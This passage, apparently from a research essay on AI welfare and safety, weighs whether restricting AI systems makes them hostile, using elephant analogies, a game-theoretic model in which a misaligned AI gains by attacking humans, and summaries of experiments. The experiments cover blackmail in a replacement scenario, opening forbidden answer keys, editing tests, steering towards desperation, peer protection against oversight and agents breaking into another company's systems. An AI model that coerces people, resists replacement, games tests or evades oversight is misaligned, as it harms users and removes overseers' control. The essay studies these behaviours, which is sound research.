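Bradley and Saad oppose releasing powerful systems without aligning them. They think there are strong moral reasons both to align such a system once it exists and not to treat it as the company treats Emma. They conclude that developers should delay building such systems until they can do both.

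### Why harsh treatment might backfire

A threat works only if its target has something to lose. An AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down or rewrite its goals has little to fear from further punishment. If shutdown would defeat its goals and it has some chance of preventing the shutdown, it has a reason to try.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this idea as a game between humans and a capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The system attacks by doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the AI system and the second is its value to humans.

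| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI system leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the system whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

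In the game, humans attack an AI system because its owner would prefer a better one. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. Nothing in the game depends on anger or suffering. Salib and Goldstein also note that the owner keeps the benefits of shutting the system down, while everyone who might take the owner's side shares the risk of retaliation.

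Salib and Goldstein argue that treating an AI system better, for instance by giving it a legal right not to be deleted, would probably not stop it from attacking humans. In one version of the game, humans can still make the system work for them but can no longer destroy it, and they are safe only as long as they keep exploiting it. While they do, the system gets 1,500 by obeying, which leaves humans with 3,500, and would get 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. If humans become kinder and stop exploiting it, the system gets 3,000 by obeying and 5,000 by attacking, so it attacks.

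Even this uneasy peace is possible only with certain payoffs. Humans must give the system more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and must keep more than 3,000 themselves or they would rather leave the system alone. The two shares must therefore total more than 4,000. In the example they total 5,000, the value of a successful one-sided attack. If such an attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, although both sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

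The AI system might also not believe a promise of protection. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so they will be tempted to withdraw it later. If they expect the system to grow stronger, they may want to attack it while they can still win.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. An AI system might trade a cancer cure for computing power to use for its own goals. Because both sides gain from trade, humans would have less reason to break their promises.

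The table gives a rough idea of how much trade would be needed to make peace the better choice for an AI system. If humans leave the system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking, a difference of 2,000. If trade were worth 100 a year to it, and each year there was a 5% chance that trade would end for some other reason, its expected gain from trading would also be 2,000 (100 ÷ 0.05). Peace would be the better choice if trade were worth any more than that. But a system that expected humans to attack would still do better by attacking, so each side would also have to trust the other not to attack.

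Property would also make milder penalties possible. A court could fine an AI system that owned property, in proportion to the offence. If the system owns nothing, the only threat available may be the shutdown it already expects. This resembles protected contact, in which elephants cooperate because they get food for it. However, San Diego kept the steel barrier, and an AI system with money and contracts would have more ways to evade its restrictions.

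Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose an approach more like raising a child, in which people gradually reduce their control over a developing AI system until it is independent, and then negotiate with it. They quote Ward's warning that "Unjust repression often leads to revolution", and agree with Totschnig that trying to control such a system could cause the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent. They expect very capable systems to escape control eventually by manipulating their overseers or getting around the restrictions. If so, a system's attitude toward people when it escapes may matter more than how long people confined it.

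Their argument resembles the elephant argument more than Salib and Goldstein's does, because they imagine a system growing weary of human control. But they offer no evidence that AI systems grow weary of anything. Salib and Goldstein's argument about incentives doesn't need this assumption, so it is stronger.

*Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay from the AI welfare nonprofit Eleos AI, is more optimistic about protecting both people and AI systems. It argues that people do not have to choose between the two, because many of the best measures would protect both. Alignment could be one such measure, since a system that wanted what people want would need fewer restrictions and would be less frustrated by those that remained. The essay acknowledges real conflicts but warns that dwelling on them could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people would overlook measures that help both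 sides. This is different from the worry that an AI system will turn hostile because people treat it as an enemy.

### The case for keeping restrictions

The backfire argument assumes that treatment has a large effect on whether a system is dangerous. But training may make a system dangerous before anybody restricts it. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both make the goal easier to achieve. Mossakowski and Grass accept this, and say that better training data would not remove such tendencies. Gentler treatment might not remove them either, since a system pursuing its own goal may take computing power even from people who have been kind to it.

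Mossakowski and Grass cite experiments in which models deceived people or ignored shutdown commands as evidence that control is failing. A defender of restrictions could use the same experiments to argue that control is necessary. The Denver dog study had a similar problem, since owners might have chained their dogs because the dogs were already aggressive.

Mistakes with AI systems may also be much harder to correct. The authorities eventually caught Moorthy, the elephant that had killed 21 people, but an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world might be impossible to recapture. Salib and Goldstein add that a system able to plan ahead would have a reason to make its first attack decisive, because a small attack would provoke people into shutting it down. Developers might therefore not get the kind of warning that keepers get when an elephant first lunges at the bars.

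Giving a system more freedom could also give it the means to do more harm. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would increase the danger if a system was strong enough to threaten people but not yet to defeat them easily, used its rights to gain power, and became so powerful that it no longer needed peace or trade. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to record how they use computing power.

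They still think that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because in their game a moderately powerful system without rights is practically certain to attack, so rights can only prevent or delay a conflict. In the terms of the earlier formula, rights may raise the severity of an attack while lowering the system's propensity to attack, which they assume is already close to its maximum. Someone who thinks that good security could hold such a system for years will reject that assumption.

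Leniency could even harm AI systems. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Carl Shulman has argued that an AI takeover could be worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power might not care about other AI systems, so people worried about AI suffering may have their own reason to support some restrictions.

Both sides could be right about part of this. The invented elephant in the earlier table became more aggressive behind a barrier but attacked less often, because people were rarely within its reach. An AI system is different if it might break through the barrier. Suppose restrictions multiply its propensity to attack by *k* and divide its opportunities by *m*, but there is a chance *q* that they fail completely. If an attack would be equally severe either way, then:

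harm with restrictions ÷ harm without them = *k* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ *m*]

With the elephant's numbers, *k* is 4 and *m* is 40. If the restrictions never fail, they cut expected harm by 90%. If they have about a 23% chance of failing, they make no difference to expected harm, and if the chance is 50%, they roughly double it.

If restrictions don't affect the system's propensity, *k* is 1 and they can't increase the harm, however often they fail. So the backfire argument holds only if restrictions make the system substantially more hostile and are fairly likely to fail. Mossakowski and Grass are confident that restrictions are likely to fail. Experiments on how treatment changes AI behaviour can help test whether restrictions increase hostility.

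### How far the comparison with animals holds

Researchers learned a lot about captive elephants by comparing them with free ones, but they can't do the same for AI models because there are no wild ones. Elephants have needs that evolved long before anybody built a zoo, and many captive elephants lived in the wild first, whereas a model has no evolved needs and no life before people began to shape it. Training gives a model its dispositions and is also a large part of how people treat it.

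If an AI model turns out to be hostile, its developers made it so one way or another, so disposition and treatment are not really competing explanations of its behaviour in the way they are for an elephant's. A more useful question is whether the hostility came from the original training, a later correction or the conditions in which people use the model. This is easier to test than in elephants, because a developer can make two identical copies of a model and treat them differently.

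Frustration may have a counterpart in AI systems, but probably a narrow one. An elephant in a small yard may want to walk, find a mate or get away from a companion. A model has no inherited wish to roam, so confining it to a closed computing environment isn't necessarily like keeping an elephant in a small yard. But a model might have learned to pursue a task persistently, and a restriction that blocked the task could give the model a reason to work around it.

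The pattern of attacks would also differ. A frustrated animal tends to attack whoever is nearest, soon after something blocks it. The system in Salib and Goldstein's game would wait until it was likely to win, then attack whoever could stop it, and it might behave perfectly until then. Years of good behaviour would therefore be less reassuring in such a system than in an elephant.

Explanations based on pain, chronic stress and early isolation are harder to apply to AI systems. In animals, these act through injured bodies, hormones and growing brains. Past frights also continue to affect a stressed elephant, whereas a model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one in the same state. Harsh treatment can have a lasting effect on such a model only if the developer saves a record that the model later sees, or trains it or its successors on what happened. Emma's company erases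 her memory to stop her from forming plans against it. So even if a model had something like stress, the stress wouldn't necessarily build up over months as it can in a caged monkey.

Punishment looks like a closer match, since developers train models partly by discouraging unwanted behaviour, but training gives a model no obvious reason to resent the trainer. An animal that a handler has hit can remember the handler, as Poco and Safari, the rescued chimpanzees, seem to remember men in uniform. Training changes a model's internal settings directly and need not leave any memory of who did it or why.

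The more relevant similarity is that punishment can teach concealment. A model that developers penalise for scheming might learn not to scheme, or only to hide it, and observers could have difficulty telling which, as they do with Moorthy.

Models also differ from elephants in that their training text describes captivity. It includes accounts of slave revolts and prison escapes, as well as novels in which machines turn on their makers. Mossakowski and Grass point out that a language model's experience is mostly second-hand, so it is exposed to the darker human impulses through what people have written. A model that developers describe as a prisoner might act like a prisoner in a story, even if nothing has frustrated it.

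If models imitate stories in this way, the description of a restriction could matter more than the restriction itself. A model described as a captive might resist more than one under tighter limits described as routine testing. If incentives drive the behaviour, resistance should depend on the model's estimate of how likely people are to shut it down or change its goals. Developers could vary the description and the expected consequences separately to see which has more effect. Stories might not make models hostile, since people have also written a great deal about prisoners who cooperated or forgave their captors.

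Captive chimpanzees may become dangerous because they learn that they are stronger than people. Salib and Goldstein describe AI power in a similar way. They class a system as low-power if people can reliably control it, and give GPT-4 as an example because its owner could turn it off instantly. Such a system has no reason to attack, since it would lose. A later system with the same goals might attack only because it could win. So if newer systems cause more trouble than older ones, that isn't good evidence that restrictions have made them hostile, because their abilities have grown too.

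The comparison between captive animals and restricted AI systems is weakest for the mechanisms with the best animal evidence, such as early isolation, and stronger for the general idea that an agent resists whatever blocks its goals. Research on elephants and chimpanzees is useful for showing what to measure and which mistakes to avoid, but it is not good evidence that a restricted AI system will become hostile to people.

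### If we caused the danger

If restrictions make an AI system dangerous, the people near it are still in danger, whoever is to blame. That the restrictions caused the danger would not by itself be enough reason to lift them.

The managers at Pilanesberg were partly responsible for the young bull elephants' attacks on rhinoceroses, but this did not reduce the danger to the rhinos. A theory about the cause of the attacks helped because it gave the managers the option of bringing in older bulls, which was better than culling the young ones.

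The cause of a system's resistance also affects how we should treat new evidence of danger. If a system resists only because of a restriction, and would stop if its developer eased it, more resistance is a poor reason to tighten the restriction. If the hostility would persist, easing the restriction could be disastrous even if imposing it was a mistake. A developer would need to know which is true before relaxing anything important, and could start with a change that is easy to reverse.

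Bradley and Saad discuss the deletion of early copies of Emma, an AI system, and argue that her makers can hardly plead self-defence when they created her knowing the danger she would pose. This is a strong objection to the company's plea but a much weaker one to protecting everybody else, because a neighbour who had no part in making Emma has not lost any claim to protection. A government could therefore restrict her for the neighbour's sake and still hold the company responsible for putting them both in that position.

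If Emma has interests, much of the burden of keeping the neighbour safe falls on her. The company then owes her more than it would if it were not to blame for her becoming dangerous. It should at least look for the least harmful restriction that works, even if that makes development slower or less profitable. San Diego's park did something similar when it paid for protected-contact facilities instead of continuing to make its elephants submit.

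Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest a tax that would shift some of the cost in this way. It would multiply two scores: how many signs of moral interests a system shows, and how badly its owner would be mistreating it if it had such interests. A system that scored 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second would incur a fifth of the maximum tax. The owner could pay less by treating the system better or by building one with fewer of those signs. If the scores were crude, though, companies might simply hide the signs.

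Developers owe none of this to a system that has no interests. For such a system, the backfire argument is only about safety, and a developer should use whichever mix of restriction and reward causes the least harm.

Bradley and Saad also consider a worldwide halt to building more advanced systems until there is an adequate plan for both alignment and ethical treatment, though they admit this may be unrealistic. A halt would avoid a problem that better treatment can only reduce. A company that has not yet built a system like Emma can still decide not to, whereas an elephant already in a zoo needs somewhere safe to live, whatever its keepers did wrong.

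## Experiments on how treatment changes AI behaviour

Researchers have begun to treat copies of the same model differently and then give them the same chance to misbehave, but the treatments differ widely. Some researchers repeatedly tell a model that its answer is wrong, some have it read about plans to replace it, and some change its internal activity directly. The effect of one treatment is weak evidence about the effects of the others, and none of them is the same as confinement.

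### Rejecting every answer

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether rejection alone makes a model break rules. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download and modify. In each conversation, the model received up to seven rejections of its answers or the same number of neutral replies. It could then misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or quitting. The team wrote 72 scenarios and ran each three times.

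The model misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections, a rise of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0). Almost all of the rise came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often after rejections. In one run, it wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the key.

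Bad treatment therefore changed the model's behaviour. But the model already misbehaved about half the time when nobody rejected its work, so rejection accounts for only about a quarter of its misbehaviour after seven rejections (15.5 of 64.7 percentage points). Kinder keepers would make an elephant with these figures safer, but they would still want the barrier.

The rejections also gave the model information that the neutral replies didn't. A model that has been told seven times that its answer is wrong has good evidence that honest methods won't work, so an answer key is an obvious thing to try next, even if the model is neither frustrated nor hostile. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a third group that gets a friendly explanation of every failure.

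Jhaveri and colleagues favour an explanation based on functional welfare, meaning a model's welfare-like dispositions and behaviours that vary with how well it represents itself as doing at its goals. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In separate conversations, they rejected the model's answers to ordinary requests four times, then had another AI model rate the frustration in the final reply from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection.

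They also trained probes, simple detectors that read an emotion-like state from a model's internal activity. When the frustration probe read one standard deviation higher just before an opportunity to misbehave, the odds of misbehaviour were about 1.3 times as high. The desperation probe gave the same figure. Seven rejections raised the frustration reading by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would multiply the odds by 1.4 if the link were causal. The rejections multiplied the odds by 1.9, so frustration as the probe measures it would explain only part of the effect.

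How frustrated the model's writing sounded did not predict whether it would misbehave. A developer who judged the model's safety by the tone of its replies could make the same mistake as a keeper who assumes a still elephant is safe.

Two further results count against a broad effect of low functional welfare. After being rejected, the model was no worse than usual at correcting arithmetic errors. The team also tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly editing its internal activity. Steering the model towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points, and steering it in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. If desperation caused the misbehaviour, we would expect steering towards it to increase misbehaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that they steered the model only slightly, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role.

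### The same rejection in other models

Gemma may be unusually sensitive to rejection. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families a range of tasks and rejected every answer, regardless of its content. After eight turns on an impossible number puzzle, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B's conversations contained strong frustration (a score of at least 5 out of 10). One reply included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but the figure was under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

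All the models faced the same rejections, so the difference must lie in the models. To find its source, the researchers compared finished models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model the calm opening of an answer to a number puzzle and let it continue. Strong frustration appeared in 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations, 2% of its base model's, and none of those from the finished Qwen and OLMo models. Assistant training seems to have made Gemma more prone to distress and the others less so, though the test used only ten conversations as starting points.

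If a Gemma model breaks a rule after repeated rejection, its treatment and its disposition both contributed, and its developer is responsible for the disposition. Jhaveri and colleagues tested only Gemma 3 27B, so rejection might have little or no effect on rule-breaking in most other models.

Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that finding a solution or proving the puzzle impossible would both be wins. Although the rejections continued, its average frustration in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. This suggests that Gemma's frustration depends partly on how people deliver bad news.

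Jhaveri and colleagues cite the work of Soligo and colleagues as showing that distress worsens a model's performance. That goes beyond the evidence, because Soligo and colleagues scored the wording of replies and noted that their tests mostly produced self-criticism rather than changes in behaviour. They did see a few refusals, including one from a Gemini model that announced it would stop responding to messages that only called its answer wrong.

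### Training away the reaction

If training caused Gemma's sensitivity, more training might reduce it. Soligo and colleagues trained the model to prefer the calm answer in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. The share of strongly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including tests with no puzzles. The model did no worse in mathematics, science or reasoning. Internal signs of negative emotion also fell, so the model had probably not just learned to hide it.

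When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. The training seems better at preventing these spirals than at helping the model recover from them.

Jhaveri and colleagues also measured rule-breaking after several kinds of extra training. They gave every retrained model the exact conversations that the original Gemma had produced under seven rejections, so a retrained model couldn't seem better merely because its own earlier replies were calmer. The figures below are changes in percentage points from the original model.

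| Extra training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Part specific to rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm worked solutions, with practice in finding errors | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral worked solutions, with the same practice | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm worked solutions, without the practice | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
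| Invented documents that present failure as normal | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

The part of the change specific to rejection is the change after seven rejections minus the change after seven neutral replies. Training on neutral worked solutions reduced misbehaviour by 16.3 points after rejections and by about 18.3 points after neutral replies. That model broke fewer rules in general, but rejection still increased its misbehaviour by about as much as before. Only the last two kinds of training clearly reduced the effect of rejection.

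Those two also made the model worse at correcting mistakes. The joyful model caught 24.5% of the errors planted in worked solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. Perhaps a model that reacts less to failure also responds less to signs that it has made a mistake. If so, something like frustration is useful to the model, as swaying may be to an elephant. But the team trained each model only once, and compared the effects of rejection and neutral replies only after seeing the data, so the trade-off needs another test.

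Ordinary practice on worked solutions left the effect of bad treatment in place, but it reduced misbehaviour without making the model worse at its job. That reduction is fairly good news for a developer who only wants the model to break fewer rules.

### Threats, trust and tedious work

A threat gives a model a reason to resist even if it has nothing like frustration. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) used a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex can learn that the company plans to replace it and that the chief executive is having an affair, which gives it a motive and the means for blackmail.

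Hryszko changed only a few sentences of Alex's instructions. One version contained neutral facts about the company. In a trusting version, Alex read that colleagues had worked with it for 18 months and valued its judgement. In a distrustful version, Alex read that staff doubted AI's reliability and that a coming review would decide whether Alex kept its role.

In 200 runs of each version, Gemini 2.5 Pro resorted to blackmail or other coercion 41.5% of the time with neutral facts, 19.0% with trust and 37.5% with distrust. Distrust did not increase coercion, contrary to Hryszko's prediction. The three other models he tested, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Grok-4, coerced people in at most 7.5% of runs of any version.

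Trust therefore helped, at least in one model, while distrust did no measurable harm. The result for distrust is some evidence against the argument that treating a model as an opponent makes it one. But Alex faced replacement in every version, so the experiment can't show what that threat itself does, and the threat may already have had most of the effect that distrust could have.

The result also suggests that incentives don't fully explain the model's behaviour. Alex's replacement was planned whether or not its colleagues liked it, so a model that cared only about avoiding replacement had the same motive in each version. It might, however, have thought that friendly colleagues would be easier to persuade honestly. Trust had a clear effect only when the model could reason in private before acting. Without private reasoning, coercion fell from 42.4% to 35.0%, which could be due to chance.

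*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an essay on an experiment with AI workers, compares sessions with and without a threat. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C", who had to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly. In the others, the manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without saying what was wrong. The experimenters separately varied the manager's tone, the fairness of the pay, and whether workers were told that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

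Only the tedious, repeatedly rejected work made much difference. After doing it, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, with shifts of about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. The experimenters found no big differences based on how the models were treated or paid. But a passing remark that somebody might lose their place is a mild threat, and a model might react more strongly to a definite plan to replace it.

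The experiment measured the models' opinions but not their behaviour. A model that writes about unions after tedious work may be continuing a familiar human story, and the essay accepts role-play as a reasonable description. Some models also showed signs of knowing that they were in a study.

The experimenters asked the models to leave notes for future copies of themselves. New copies that read notes from the tedious sessions were also more critical of the system, even though their own work was easy. Many companies already let AI agents keep such notes, so bad treatment of one copy could affect the next even if the model itself has no memory.

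### Steering towards desperation and pain

The largest effects come from steering. Jhaveri and colleagues report that when Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards desperation, its rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72% and its rate of reward hacking (getting the reward for a task without properly doing it) rose from 5% to 70%.

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that a model's goals can't fully explain this, because steering changed neither the goals nor the model's understanding of its situation. It is hard to be sure that the model's understanding stayed the same. A model steered to be more desperate may judge that its position is worse or that it has fewer honest options, and choose blackmail for that reason.

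Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for something like pain. They gave 25 models sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. They also used control sentences about things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations, and then calculated:

pain direction = average activity on pain sentences − average activity on control sentences

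After removing patterns already prominent in the control sentences, they added this direction to a model's activity while it worked. They tested the effect on three Qwen models, which had to press one of two buttons. The table shows the percentage of times the 32-billion-parameter version chose the first option, without steering and with equally strong steering in different directions.

| First option | Alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction | No steering |
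|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the user's photos | Nothing happens | 75 | 59 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Erase the user's photos | Switch on a lamp | 83 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Erase its own weights | Switch on a lamp | 88 | 36 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Give the user a false answer | Give a correct one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stop the conversation | Carry on | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting every copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would destroy the model, so a model retaliating against its user would have no reason to choose that. The model also wasn't trying to end something like pain. When offered free relief or a switch connected to nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time with pain steering and 86% without. When the team asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts.

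Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering made the model give less weight to consequences, and don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. They compare its failure to seek relief with the passivity of animals that can't escape pain. The comparison is loose, because helpless animals usually do nothing, while this model kept choosing the destructive button.

The effect also depended on the dose falling within a narrow range. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. The researchers had given the models extra training to stop them from denying that they had any feelings, so the exact rates may not apply to the released versions.

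The most useful result for judging ordinary mistreatment involved no steering. In 140 conversations, users manipulated, insulted or dismissed the model, which could then delete their photos. It never chose to delete them in 560 opportunities. Because these came from only 140 conversations, the true rate could still be about 2%, but that is far below the 75% that steering produced.

Across the 25 models, activity along the pain direction rose when a user manipulated the model or repeatedly rejected its work. Threats of shutdown raised activity along the fear direction much more than along the pain direction, and steering towards fear led to few harmful choices. A restriction enforced by threats might therefore affect a model differently from constant rejection, though this inference combines two separate experiments.

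These findings don't contradict the rise in rule-breaking that Jhaveri and colleagues found in Gemma, because the models and the temptations were different. An answer key is useful to a model that can't solve its puzzle, while deleting family photos benefits no one. Ordinary mistreatment may make a model more likely to take a forbidden shortcut without making it destructive.

Steering experiments can show what a model would do in a certain internal state, but not whether bad treatment ever puts it in that state. They are like giving a calm elephant a drug that makes it charge. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, give one reason not to dismiss them. In seven models, they made the hidden record of the text a model had already read more positive or negative, without changing the text itself. The model's later choices shifted in proportion.

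If bad treatment changes that record in a similar way, it could keep affecting a model's choices for the rest of a long conversation without leaving any sign in the text, which would be a limited counterpart to chronic stress. But Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of this kind in two models, including Gemma 3 27B, the model in which rejection increased rule-breaking.

### Saying that a behaviour is allowed

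The way developers word a model's training instructions can also greatly change its behaviour. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learned reward hacking in training also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and helping malicious people. When the instructions said that the hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Hryszko puts the reduction at 75% to 90%.

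MacDiarmid and colleagues think this happens because models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too. Since cheating is a sign of bad character only when it isn't allowed, a model that learns to cheat against the rules may come to act like that sort of person.

This comes close to a self-fulfilling label, in which marking a behaviour as forbidden makes a model worse when it learns that behaviour. But the developers changed only what the behaviour meant, without treating the model more kindly or giving it more freedom.

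*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studies the same technique, sketches a simple theory of how it works. Training pushes a behaviour up to the level that earns the most reward. An instruction asking for the behaviour has already pushed it part of the way, so there is less left for training to change:

change in ordinary use = *k* × (level that training rewards − level that the instruction already produces)

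Here *k* is the share of the change that carries over to conversations without the instruction. Suppose a model normally cheats on 5% of tasks, and training rewards cheating until it cheats on all of them. Training without the instruction adds 95 percentage points. If the instruction alone makes the model cheat on 80% of tasks, training with it adds only 20 points. If *k* is 1, the model would then cheat on 25% of tasks in ordinary use instead of 100%. The theory predicts that instructions that bring out more bad behaviour during training leave less of it afterwards, and the paper's experiments support this.

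Permission does not remove the behaviour completely. Another 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, reports that the unwanted traits rarely appear by default but return easily when a prompt resembles the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same problem in a related method, where even a prompt negating the original instruction often brought the misbehaviour back. Such a model may resemble Moorthy, the captured elephant, if he has learned to be gentle with his handlers but is still dangerous to strangers.

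### A way to report a problem

Developers could also leave a rule in place and give the model something acceptable to do when it gets stuck. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. A model could cheat by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. In some runs it could also report the fault to an independent authority, and in some it had a written policy against cheating.

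| What the model had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| A reporting channel | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| The channel and the policy | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from 360 runs. With both the channel and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, so the models weren't using reports as an excuse to give up.

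It is less clear whether the channel itself reduced cheating, because Gomez's instructions also told models that reporting a problem was always preferable to cheating. The channel and this advice together worked hardly better than a single sentence against cheating, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding both to the policy seems to have helped more, but the whole experiment used only nine problems. A fairer test would describe the channel without recommending it.

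Even without an official channel, models could have mentioned the faults in their final answers. They expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in the final answer in only 12%. Having an official channel, or being told to use it, seems to have made them more willing to report what they had noticed.

Gomez summarises an earlier study of blackmail in which a reporting channel cut harmful actions from 38.7% to 1.2% across ten models. Trusting language had a far smaller effect in Hryszko's experiment, although the two studies used different sets of models and somewhat different versions of the scenario.

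AI agents also need an alternative outside experiments. Gomez describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, given security tasks that were impossible as set up, looked for workarounds and ended up breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI's own review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the contributing causes. This resembles frustration in an animal, because the trouble began when something blocked the goal. The remedy is similar to protected contact, which let elephants walk away from a training session but kept the steel barrier in place.

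### Models that look after each other

Treating models better could weaken oversight if they conclude that other models should be treated well too. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that developers monitor, correct and shut down models to keep them under control, but these measures might harm the models if they have interests. A model that cares about other models' welfare might therefore have a motive to protect them from oversight. This would be a particular problem when a developer uses one model to check another.

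Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven work settings and found a good deal of behaviour that looks like concern. Some models comforted an AI assistant after a reviewer had insulted it. When a user asked for an experiment that might distress another model, models sometimes gave the subject a way to leave, though nobody had asked for one. Claude Opus 4.8 did this 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%.

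Claude and Gemini showed more concern for models of their own family than for other models, while Grok showed less for its own. Such favouritism could be worrying if a developer used one Claude model to monitor another.

But this concern hasn't been shown to make current models collude, as Cassel and colleagues acknowledge. They saw no model secretly sabotage an experiment on another model. The models usually protected the subject openly, by voicing concerns, refusing the request, or adding safeguards that the user could see in the code. Some agents joined the break-in that Gomez describes partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, but it is unclear whether they were concerned about the other agents' welfare.

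Claude might have reasons other than concern for protecting other models. It might add an exit to an experiment because the request resembles other harmful requests, or share computing time because that serves a larger goal. Protective steps were more common when the user described the work as welfare research, so a developer who talks a lot about AI welfare might encourage them. Testing whether that makes models harder to oversee would require a separate experiment in which one model has to report on another and researchers vary how much the report would harm the second model.

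### Confinement itself

None of these experiments varies how tightly people confine a model. Gemma had the same tools and the same forbidden answer key whether or not its work was rejected, and Alex faced the same planned replacement whether or not its colleagues trusted it. The closest thing to a restriction is Gomez's written policy, which cut cheating by more than half overall, although one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with the policy than without it. But a written policy differs from confinement because it informs a model of what people want while leaving it able to do otherwise.

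A direct test would give one copy of a model few tools and close monitoring, and another copy more freedom, while both worked on the same tasks. Researchers would then give both copies the same setting and the same chance to break a rule, with their earlier conversations still in context. If the copies stayed in their original settings, the restricted one might misbehave less only because it could do less.

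The researchers should also vary whether the limits interfere with the task. If only limits that interfered led to misbehaviour, the cause would be a blocked goal, and a reporting channel might be enough to fix it. Misbehaviour under limits that never affected the work would be much better evidence that confinement itself is the cause.

The existing results give a rough idea of how large an effect would matter. Seven rejections made Gemma about 1.3 times as likely to misbehave. Suppose confinement had the same effect on a model but cut its opportunities to do harm to a fortieth, as the barrier did for the invented elephant. By the earlier formula, confinement would increase expected harm only if it failed completely more than about 75% of the time. Steering towards desperation made blackmail about 3.3 times as likely, and an effect of that size would lower the threshold to about 29%.
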